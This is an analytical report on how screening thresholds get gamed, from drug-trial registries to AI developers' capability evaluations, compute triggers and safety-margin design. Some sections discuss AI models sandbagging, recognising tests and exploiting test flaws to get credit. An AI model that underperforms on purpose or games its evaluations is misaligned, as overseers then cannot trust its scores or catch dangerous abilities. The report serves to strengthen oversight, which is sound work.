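Drug companies also test in stages. A phase II trial examines safety and effectiveness in a fairly small group of patients. A phase III trial is larger, and the FDA relies mainly on its results to decide whether a company can sell the drug. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a drug no better than the comparison would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

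Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, examined 12,621 results from 4,977 trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no excess of results just on the significant side of the 5% threshold, even though so much money depends on significance. Earlier researchers had found such an excess in academic journals in several fields. Adda and colleagues think the registry may differ partly because no journal editor selects what goes into it.

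One company's reporting mistake could have reversed this finding. Colgate-Palmolive entered exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, presumably meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues left these out because they would have created a substantial spike at the threshold.

The phase III trials of smaller companies showed a suspicious jump in the number of results at the 5% significance threshold, and the number stayed high beyond it. A narrow cluster just past the threshold would suggest that someone had nudged results across it, whereas a lasting increase suggests that companies had kept some unsuccessful results out of the registry. The trials of the ten largest companies showed no statistically significant jump, and neither did those of sponsors outside the industry, such as universities. There was also no meaningful jump in the trials' secondary outcomes, on which much less depends.

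The share of significant results in trials sponsored by companies also rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. A company that drops its weak drugs after phase II would produce a similar rise without manipulating any data. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs have significant results in phase II, and the company continues with 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. If every drug then repeats its earlier result, 30 of the 40 drugs in phase III will have significant results, and the share will have risen from 40% to 75%.

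To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a drug's chance of continuing depended on its phase II result, then calculated what phase III results would look like if companies had only chosen which drugs to continue.

| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
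| Share of the rise that selective continuation explains | 85% | 29% |
| Rise left unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |
| Range of the explained share under other definitions of a large company | 57–101% | 19–44% |

For the largest companies, the unexplained 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. Smaller companies continued more often after weak results, so selection can explain less of their later success. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose, but they leave testing this to others.

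The calculation assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as a similar drug did in phase II. This is debatable, since a larger trial can detect the same effect more easily, which would raise the share of significant results without any misconduct. But this should also happen at large companies, and their results show little unexplained gap. Hidden failures therefore remain a plausible explanation for at least part of the gap among smaller companies, though the registry data cannot prove it.

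### Which features carry over

The cases differ in more than the size of the effect. Each description below is for the period in which researchers looked for manipulation.

| Case | Who produced the figure | How precisely they could control it | What they gained | Who else checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York charities at $100,000 | The charity | Closely | No fee for an accountant's review | No independent accountant required below the line |
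| US companies at $75 million | The company, from market prices | Loosely | No auditor's report on controls | Investors and regulators could read the filing |
| Italian public works | The buyer's own engineer | Closely | More freedom to choose the bidders | Fewer reports to the anti-corruption authority |
| Regents examinations | Teachers at the student's school | Closely, above all in essays | A pass for the student | Another teacher at the same school, in some subjects |
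| Drug trials | The company running the trial | Less closely | A better chance of approval | A public registry and the drug regulator |

The amount at stake is a poor guide to how much manipulation to expect. Approval of a drug can be worth a great deal of money, yet the largest companies' results show almost no sign of manipulation, while teachers with nothing obvious to gain raised more than four in ten of the scores just below the threshold. In terms of the earlier model, the difficulty and risk of distortion seem to have varied more than the benefit. A teacher could find an extra mark in an essay within minutes and feel kind about it. A drug company would have to falsify records or hide a trial, and a regulator would then review its results.

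This probably applies to other staged assessments too. When the first stage depends on the judgement of someone whose organisation would bear the burden of the second, scores can drift across the threshold even if management offers no bonus and makes no threat. A lack of financial reasons to cheat therefore doesn't show that a screen is sound, and an organisation would do better to ask how easily someone could move a score by a few points and whether a sympathetic colleague would object.

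The rule for re-examining results also carries over, and it is cheap to change. New York got rid of most of the manipulation by stopping one-sided re-marking, before it paid for any central marking. An organisation that screens products could re-examine either every result within a few points of its trigger, above and below, or none of them. Exams are easier to check independently, though, because papers are easy to send to strangers and any qualified teacher can mark them. An outsider who checks a more complicated screen may need access to the assessed organisation's equipment, records and staff.

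How precisely people can control the screened figure mainly affects how easy gaming is to detect. The charities could choose their revenue figure almost to the dollar, and their clustering at the threshold was easy to see. Companies could influence their float but not set it exactly, so the modest bump at $75 million may understate how many tried to game the threshold. A smooth distribution is stronger evidence against gaming when people could have hit the threshold exactly.

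The drug trials show that judging a screen by its second-stage results can mislead. The cases that reach that stage are not a random sample, so a striking difference between the stages may reflect sensible selection rather than gaming. Adda and colleagues could distinguish selection from gaming only because the registry held early results for drugs that went no further.

These percentages don't transfer to other screens. The 44% figure applies to New York teachers under one set of marking rules, and the response to Sarbanes-Oxley faded within a decade although the threshold did not change. Researchers also tend to study thresholds where they already suspect manipulation and good data exist, so even an average over many such studies would not give the rate of manipulation for an ordinary screen.

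## What is known about gaming of screening steps in AI?

No published study appears to have measured bunching under an AI trigger, whether the trigger is a benchmark score or an amount of training compute. The evidence consists of a few disputes between developers and critics, some test results that show how far a score can move, and developers' own accounts of their testing. None of it proves that a developer gamed a screen. In several cases a developer missed or reinterpreted its own rule, and in others the evidence shows only that gaming would have been easy.

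### Why nobody has measured bunching in training compute

The legal triggers at 10^25 and 10^26 operations suit a bunching study in that they are public and the same for every developer, but such a study also needs many cases close to the trigger. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected only 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, rising to more than 200 by 2030. These counts include models far above the trigger, so only a few of the 10 projected for 2026 would be close enough to use.

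The European trigger is lower, at 10^25 operations, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. That should eventually give researchers more data. But a developer that needs 10^26 operations for a competitive model can hardly keep it under 10^25, so any bunching just below the European trigger would have to come from smaller developers. Developers also had less reason to avoid the trigger before August 2026, when the European rules were due to become enforceable.

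Researchers also lack the figures. According to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), most well-known commercial models come without a published compute total, so its table relies on outside estimates, such as 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5. JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to make such estimates. One uses the size of the model and its training data, as in the formula given earlier. The other uses the hardware:

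training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the European trigger. At 35%, it is 9.1 × 10^24, just under. An outsider would rarely know the percentage that precisely, and errors of this size would blur any jump at the trigger.

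A developer could also keep a large model out of Europe. The European data would then contain few models above the trigger, even though no developer had moved one below it. Similarly, some New York charities seem to have dropped out of the federal data instead of bunching.

### A lower compute figure with an ordinary explanation

A low compute figure does not prove gaming, as GPT-5 shows. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. That pattern might well draw suspicion from someone looking for developers that understate their compute.

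Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a technical explanation for the drop in compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later training that refines a model. New methods for teaching models to reason step by step then made the later stage much more productive, so a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training stays at $2 million, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

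OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, with competitors gaining on it. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted by Transformer, believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 seemed worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

These are outsiders' estimates and inferences about motive, and OpenAI may have had other reasons as well. Avoiding California's trigger is unlikely to have been one of them, since SB 53 did not become law until the month after GPT-5's release. A developer trying to stay under a legal trigger would also have to keep its later models under it, but Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

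The comparison also depends on what counts as training, and an honest developer could report either the compute for the final training run or the total for development. Epoch compared only the final runs, for which GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. It thinks the total for GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

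### Anthropic's account of its 2024 tests

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully kept to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described "a small number of instances" in which it fell short, and a longer account on the company's policy page listed four, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

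The other three are more relevant to how a model can get a low score. Anthropic had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring Anthropic to update it first. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in effective compute. It relied on rough predictions because its methods could not give confident ones.

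The missing elicitation could matter a great deal. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time.

In the same document, Anthropic said it believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It considered the replacement autonomy tests better than the originals and said an internal report had recorded the missing techniques.

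A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* was more worried about the new rules than about the old lapses. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that its tests had missed some of a deployed model's capabilities and that the model was over the limit, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The new policy allowed interim safeguards that gave the same assurance as the full ones. The commenter thought this could let a model stay in use more or less indefinitely if the full safeguards proved unworkable, and called the change "slightly worse".

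These are admitted lapses, but they fall well short of proof of gaming. The three-day delay is, if anything, evidence against it, since Anthropic says it used the time to improve elicitation, which tends to raise scores. Nobody has shown that stronger tests would have put a model over a limit, or that anyone left out a technique to keep a model under one. However, the assurance that the lapses made little difference comes from Anthropic itself.

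### "Not frontier" and "experimental"

In two disputes from 2025, a label determined what outsiders could see. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, the document in which developers report a model's safety tests. The company said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Critics objected that the model improved on its predecessor GPT-4o, especially at coding, and that outsiders learn what a developer tested mainly through system cards. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was less capable than o3, which it released the same week.

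That reply is partly convincing, because a weaker model is less likely to bring a new danger if a more capable one has been through full testing. But it depends on how closely the two models resemble each other, and a model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task. Outsiders could not check this without the test results, and because of the label, the developer did not have to publish those in a system card.

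Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model and that Google had earlier promised to be open about safety testing. About 60 British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

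In both disputes, the public record shows that a document was published late or not at all. It does not show that the assessment was late or missing, since a developer can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. It is also unclear whether either company chose its label to avoid publishing the document or would have used that label anyway. Still, the labels served as screening steps without scores, and neither company had published a number that would let others apply them.

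### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had treated that way. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level.

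The complaint mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though critics disagreed, and said it would clarify it.

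The screen worked here, since OpenAI placed the model in the stricter category without definite proof that it belonged there. The dispute is about what the category required. OpenAI read the rule as including a second condition that exempted the model from some of the requirements, but critics did not think the rule included it. It would help to know when OpenAI adopted this narrower reading. If it did so before it had the model's results, the rule was badly drafted. Adopting it afterwards would look much more like gaming, although staff might still have sincerely believed that the narrower meaning was the original one.

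### When judgement replaces a test

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this judgment was subjective. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model under the safeguards it chose, but that the process behind the decision was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable successor.

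Thezvi gives several reasons. In a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically, weak elicitation made the result less trustworthy, and Anthropic had no alternative test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had only three working days with an early version of the model, which he considers too short for more than limited automated tests.

Anthropic responded with the additional sabotage report, and a company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer for more. But when tests can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the conclusion depends on who is judging, and here the judges worked for the developer. The developer could therefore have gamed the decision, though nothing in the public record suggests that it did.

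A clearer example of a moving threshold came a few months later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which then covered any model that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that, if the wording was taken literally, many models already gave significant help. It still concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk the policy was meant to address. It added that it would probably revise the wording.

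On May 26, Anthropic rewrote the rule "to better track the threat model of concern". To its credit, it had admitted the problem and announced the likely revision in advance. It may also be right that the old wording was poor. But Anthropic knew its model met the literal rule when it decided that the rule meant something else and then rewrote it. Outsiders can't tell whether the same people would have found the wording defective if no model had met it.

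Such disputes are common partly because the rules are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless companies publish change logs and reasons. The scores cover only written frameworks, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

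### Similar abilities, different consequences

In April 2026, two powerful models appeared within about two weeks of each other. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, which brought further safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least as capable, according to the comparison in Anterola and colleagues, but it activated no protocol under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had mentioned cyber attacks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

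The comparison relies on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. AISI's own figures differ somewhat.

| Model | Complete attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
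| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card |

The first row comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the next two from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By AISI's figures, GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the earlier 3 of 10 in a note. But their profile of Mythos Preview combines two versions of the model, because it lists the 6 of 10 beside a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that AISI reported for the earlier version.

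Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models with confidence. If the later version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally able, a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3, in either direction, would occur by chance more than a third of the time, and one at least as wide as 6 to 2 about one time in six. Other results suggest that the later version was stronger. It completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April version as much stronger.

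The basic point about the two policies still holds after these corrections, since both models could complete the attack and only one company had a cyber threshold. Anthropic still restricted the stronger version, releasing it to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme instead of to the general public. A company can act cautiously without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to check its decision against. There is no evidence that Anthropic dropped the cyber category to spare this model, and its earlier policy had no settled cyber threshold to avoid.

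Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum rule under which any complete run of the simulated attack would lead to stronger safeguards. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards, but with the kind of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet the condition. This makes the rule suitably cautious, but a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts, and so not trigger the rule, about 35% of the time.

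Besides the number of attempts, a tester could exploit the limit on how much text a model can process, measured in tokens. If the limit is low enough, a capable model might never finish the attack. Anterola and colleagues cite performance gains of up to 59% when the limit rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, so they want the limit fixed in advance.

### How much a scoring rule can decide

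METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show how much the scoring method can change the result for the same model. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

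In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds legitimately four times, fails three times, and gets credit three times by exploiting a flaw in the test.

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

The time horizon is defined by a 50% success rate, which the model falls short of under the first treatment and exceeds under the other two. Such differences, repeated over many long tasks, can change the estimated horizon substantially.

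Each treatment is defensible. A model that exploits a flaw hasn't done the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding the flaw may itself take a worrying kind of skill, which are reasons to count the attempt as a success in a cautious screen. If a developer's trigger for a full assessment were a time horizon of 24 hours, counting exploits as failures could let it skip an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that a more generous count would require. The example shows how much a developer could gain by choosing the rule after seeing the results, though it isn't evidence of gaming, because METR published the alternatives.

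AISI faces a similar choice in its time-horizon tests, where it normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A consistent low limit is sensible for tracking progress over time, but in a safety screen it would amount to weak elicitation.

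### Models that recognise a test

A developer or tester could lower the score, and the model itself might also do so by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. Even a scrupulous developer could then get a falsely low score.

Anthropic had another Claude model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities for signs of sandbagging or refusal. A researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. If the check caught every instance, finding none in 1,000 would suggest a true rate below about 0.3%. But Anthropic warned that the check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model did not mention in its written reasoning.

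The model could also often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't say so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with misuse. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. The model may also rely partly on suspicion of a test to spot misuse in general, so that suppressing this suspicion would weaken its judgement in real use as well as in tests.

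The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts, concludes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This is a reason to distrust low scores, but it isn't evidence that a dangerous model has already passed a company's screen by sandbagging.

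thezvi suggests comparing results across related subjects. If a model does well on harmless biology but unexpectedly badly on the dangerous kind, someone should ask why. The same comparison could expose weak elicitation by the developer, although it would not reveal which of the two had caused the low score.

### Grading the evidence

None of the public cases includes evidence that someone chose a measurement, label or interpretation to get under a trigger. In the table, "contested interpretation" means that the facts fit either gaming or an innocent explanation, and "opportunity" means that someone could have gamed the result but nothing suggests they did. Companies hold most of the missing evidence, so the lack of proven cases is weak evidence about how often gaming occurs.

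| Case | Grade | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute near legal triggers | Opportunity | Itemised compute figures for many models |
| GPT-5's lower compute | Opportunity, with a good technical explanation | OpenAI's planning records |
| Anthropic's 2024 tests | Admitted lapses, gaming unproven | A rerun of the same tests with full elicitation |
| GPT-4.1 as "not frontier" | Contested interpretation | A definition of "frontier" dated before the release, and the test results |
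| Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" | Contested interpretation | Dates of the safety tests and of the decision on the label |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Contested interpretation | Internal guidance on the disputed sentence from before the tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Opportunity | Independent judgements from the same evidence |
| Anthropic's revised weapons threshold | Contested interpretation | Earlier records of what the wording was meant to cover |
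| Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold | Opportunity | Internal reasons for dropping the category |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Opportunity | A rule on cheating fixed before testing |

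## How far do safety margins and overlapping criteria protect a screen?

Nobody knows how often developers game their screens, but a designer can try to build a screen that still works when some of them do. The designer can set the trigger well below the dangerous level, and can also use several triggers, any one of which starts a full assessment. Both methods work well against random error, but they need changes when the people measuring want a low score.

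### Margins against random error

According to guidance from a joint committee of international measurement bodies (JCGM, 2012), if a factory accepts every item that measures within a limit, an item that only just passes may have a 50% chance of really being over it. A more cautious factory accepts only items that measure some distance inside the limit. Measurement specialists call that distance a *guard band*, and ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, describes it as a "safety factor".

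For an AI screen, the limit is the score at which a model becomes dangerous, and the guard band is the distance from there down to the trigger. If random errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of s, then

trigger = dangerous level − z × s

where z depends on how much risk the designer accepts. The table uses JCGM's values of z, with a dangerous level of 60 and a standard error of two points.

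| Chance that a model exactly at the dangerous level passes | z | Margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.7 | 58.3 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.6 | 57.4 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 3.3 | 56.7 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.7 | 55.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.2 | 53.8 |

More dangerous models pass less often. With the 5% margin, a model whose true score is 62 would pass about 0.4% of the time. More precise measurement allows a smaller margin. On a 100-question test, the score of a model that answers about half the questions correctly has a standard error of five points, which requires a margin of 8.2 points. Reducing the standard error to two points takes about 600 questions.

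A guard band can also put the trigger above the limit instead of below it. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory screens farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, so that it can be 95% confident the sample is over the limit. This protects farmers from false accusations, but a sample with a true value of 2.37 is as likely to pass as to need a second test. A screen meant to avoid misses would put the trigger at about 1.63.

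These margins are too small if the developer can choose among results. Suppose the margin is set so that a model at the dangerous level passes 5% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the lowest score, that model passes 40% of the time. Getting this back down to 5% would take a margin of 5.1 points instead of 3.3.

The margins also don't cover errors that always go in the same direction, such as weak elicitation, which lowers every score. JCGM assumes that the laboratory has already corrected any significant systematic error it knows about. In the invented *STREAM* example, the strongest set-up raised the same model's score by more than 16 points, which is more than any margin in the table would cover.

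A factory knows its limit exactly, but an AI developer has to guess which benchmark score corresponds to a danger such as real help with a biological weapon. Suppose that guess has a standard error of six points. If this error is independent of the test's own standard error of two points, the combined standard error is √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3 points, and the 5% margin grows from 3.3 points to 10.4. Adding questions to the test would hardly reduce the margin, because it would shrink only the test's own error.

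### Margins against gaming

If developers know about the margin, they aim for the new trigger. When the trigger drops from 60 to 55, a developer that would have aimed for 59 aims for 54. The margin helps because a dangerous model then has further to go. In the simple model described earlier, a developer will lower a score by at most B/c points, where B is what it gains by escaping the full assessment and c is the cost of each point. No model at or above the dangerous level can profitably escape if the margin m is at least that large:

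m ≥ B/c

In the earlier example, B was $2 million and c was $0.4 million per point, so the window was five points. If the trigger is 55, a developer can still profit by getting a model with a true score of 58 to score below it, but that model is harmless. Doing the same for a model with a true score of 60 would cost $2 million, as much as it would save.

As a first approximation, the margin for gaming and the margin for chance add up:

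total margin = B/c + 1.645 × s = 5 + 3.3 = 8.3 points

The trigger is then 51.7. The sum is exact if the developer sees its score before deciding how far to lower it, for example by dropping questions. The developer can remove at most five more points, so a model at 60 escapes only if random error has already brought its score below 56.7, which happens 5% of the time.

A smaller margin may be enough if the developer has to decide before the test how much to distort its score, as it does with weak prompts. It then pays for a better chance of passing without knowing whether the distortion will change the result. In this example, each point of distortion raises that chance by at most 20 percentage points. That increase is worth slightly less than the $0.4 million it costs, so the developer would not distort the score at all. If distortion were slightly cheaper, gaming would be worthwhile again.

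The formula's weakness is that B and c are guesses. If a point actually costs $0.2 million, the window is ten points, and a margin of 8.3 lets models with true scores up to 61.7 avoid the full assessment even without luck. B can also rise, for instance when the full assessment becomes more thorough, and a margin that was large enough then becomes too small.

A designer could roughly estimate c by paying a team to lower a harmless model's score without changing the model, and recording how long it took. The team might find that some distortions, such as a milder product description, take almost no effort, and no margin is wide enough to protect against those. Fixed rules about prompts, tools and categories make distortion harder, so they have to be set before the margin.

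A developer could also shrink a margin by overstating the precision of its tests. Anti-doping authorities have a rule that would prevent this. According to ILAC, they set the margin at 1.645 times the largest standard error they allow, and every laboratory uses that margin regardless of its own precision. In doping control the margin protects the athlete, but a fixed margin would work equally well to guard against missed risks.

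### What a margin costs

A margin sends harmless cases to full assessment. Suppose 30 models have true scores from 50 to 54, 20 have scores from 55 to 59 and 10 have scores from 60 to 64, with each group spread evenly over the whole numbers in its range. Only the last 10 are dangerous. Ignoring random error, a five-point window gives the following results.

| Trigger | Developers' behaviour | Dangerous models assessed | Harmless models assessed |
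|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | All report honestly | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | All game when it pays | 0 | 0 |
| 51.7 | All report honestly | 10 | 38 |
| 51.7 | All game when it pays | 10 | 12 |

Without a margin, the screen works perfectly if all developers are honest and fails completely if they all game it. With the margin, it catches all ten dangerous models in both cases, but honest developers have to carry out 38 unnecessary assessments. They could avoid 26 of these by gaming the screen, without putting anyone in danger. A margin therefore creates the most work for honest developers, which may tempt some of them to game the screen.

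How often a screen makes wrong decisions depends heavily on how many cases lie just below the dangerous level. JCGM observes that wrong decisions are rare when a factory seldom produces items near the limit, and common when it often does. Gaming moves cases towards the trigger, so an error rate calculated from honest results may be too low. ILAC also warns that a rule with an average risk of 2% may accept an individual item that has nearly a 50% chance of being over the limit.

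### Whether AI developers calculate their margins

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of Europe's Code of Practice, has the most explicit requirement for a safety margin. Developers that sign the Code must include one when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin should account for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements in the model after testing, and failed or bypassed safeguards. Developers must also describe the margin in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

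The Code has no formula for the safety margin and lets the developer choose its size. The margin also applies to the final decision about risk, not to the lighter tests that can lead to a fuller assessment. Developers must describe and justify the trigger points for those tests, so the AI Office can ask where a figure came from.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers that want to follow the Code, suggests lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before new teams get access or the model gets new tools. It has only a placeholder for the justification of these trigger points. That is reasonable in a template, but each developer still has to do the calculation that justifies them.

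Under the older METR template for less advanced developers, a developer publishes two sets of benchmark scores. If a model scores below the first set, the developer is confident that it has not reached a dangerous capability. The second set is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. Publishing both is useful because anyone can subtract one from the other to find the margin. If the two scores were 45% and 60%, an outsider could ask why 15 points is enough.

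Anthropic's old policy called for a safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective compute. But six is near the bottom of Heim's 5- to 20-fold range for improvements after pre-training, so the margin would cover a modest improvement but not a large one.

No published policy appears to base its margin on a measured error or to estimate the effect of gaming. Part of the reason is a lack of data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that estimates of risk from advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers often come from expert opinion instead of historical records. But a lack of data can't be the whole reason, because a developer can easily calculate the random error of its own benchmarks.

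Who chooses the margin may matter more than the formula used to calculate it. Under ILAC's guidelines, the customer specifies the rule for passing an item because the customer bears the risk if a bad item passes. The laboratory and customer agree on the rule before any measurement. An AI developer usually chooses its own margin, although other people would suffer most of the harm if the screen missed a risk.

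### Several triggers, any one of which is enough

A second screen can catch dangerous cases that the first one missed. Suppose that each of two screens flags 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. If either is enough to start a full assessment, then

share flagged = 1 − (share the first passes × share the second passes)

For dangerous cases this is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. For harmless cases it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

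| Arrangement | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two, fully correlated | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two, independent | 96% | 19% |
| Any of three, independent | 99% | 27% |
| Both of two required, independent | 64% | 1% |

If 10 of 100 cases are dangerous, adding a second, independent screen raises the number of full assessments from 17 to about 27. If assessors still recognise 95% of the dangerous cases they receive, the system catches 91% of all dangerous cases instead of 76%.

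A second screen adds nothing if it always agrees with the first. Real screens usually overlap only in part. If the first catches 80% of dangerous cases and the second catches half of those the first misses, the two together flag 90%. A designer can find out how much the screens overlap only by fully assessing some cases that both have cleared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the use of different thresholds in tandem as an open question.

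If a case has to set off both triggers rather than either one, the share of dangerous cases flagged falls to 64%. Microsoft's arrangement partly works this way, because most models undergo its benchmark tests only if they have already met a legal compute threshold. A developer can truthfully say that it uses two criteria under either arrangement, so readers have to check how the criteria combine.

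### The highest score or the average

Some screens combine several scores into one number. NVIDIA uses the highest score, so a defence product that scores 4, 1 and 1 needs a detailed assessment. If NVIDIA used the average, which is 2, engineers would only have to document their test results. Averaging lets two low scores offset a high one, but being simple in other ways doesn't make a weapon-related product safer.

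An average is also easier to game than a highest score. A developer can work on whichever score is easiest to lower, because a one-point drop on any test reduces the average by the same amount. It can also add a test on which the model does poorly. If a model scores 70% and 50% on two benchmarks, its average is 60%, and adding a third benchmark on which it scores 30% lowers the average to 50%. If the screen uses the highest score instead, adding a test can never lower the result, and the developer has to lower every score that is over the trigger.

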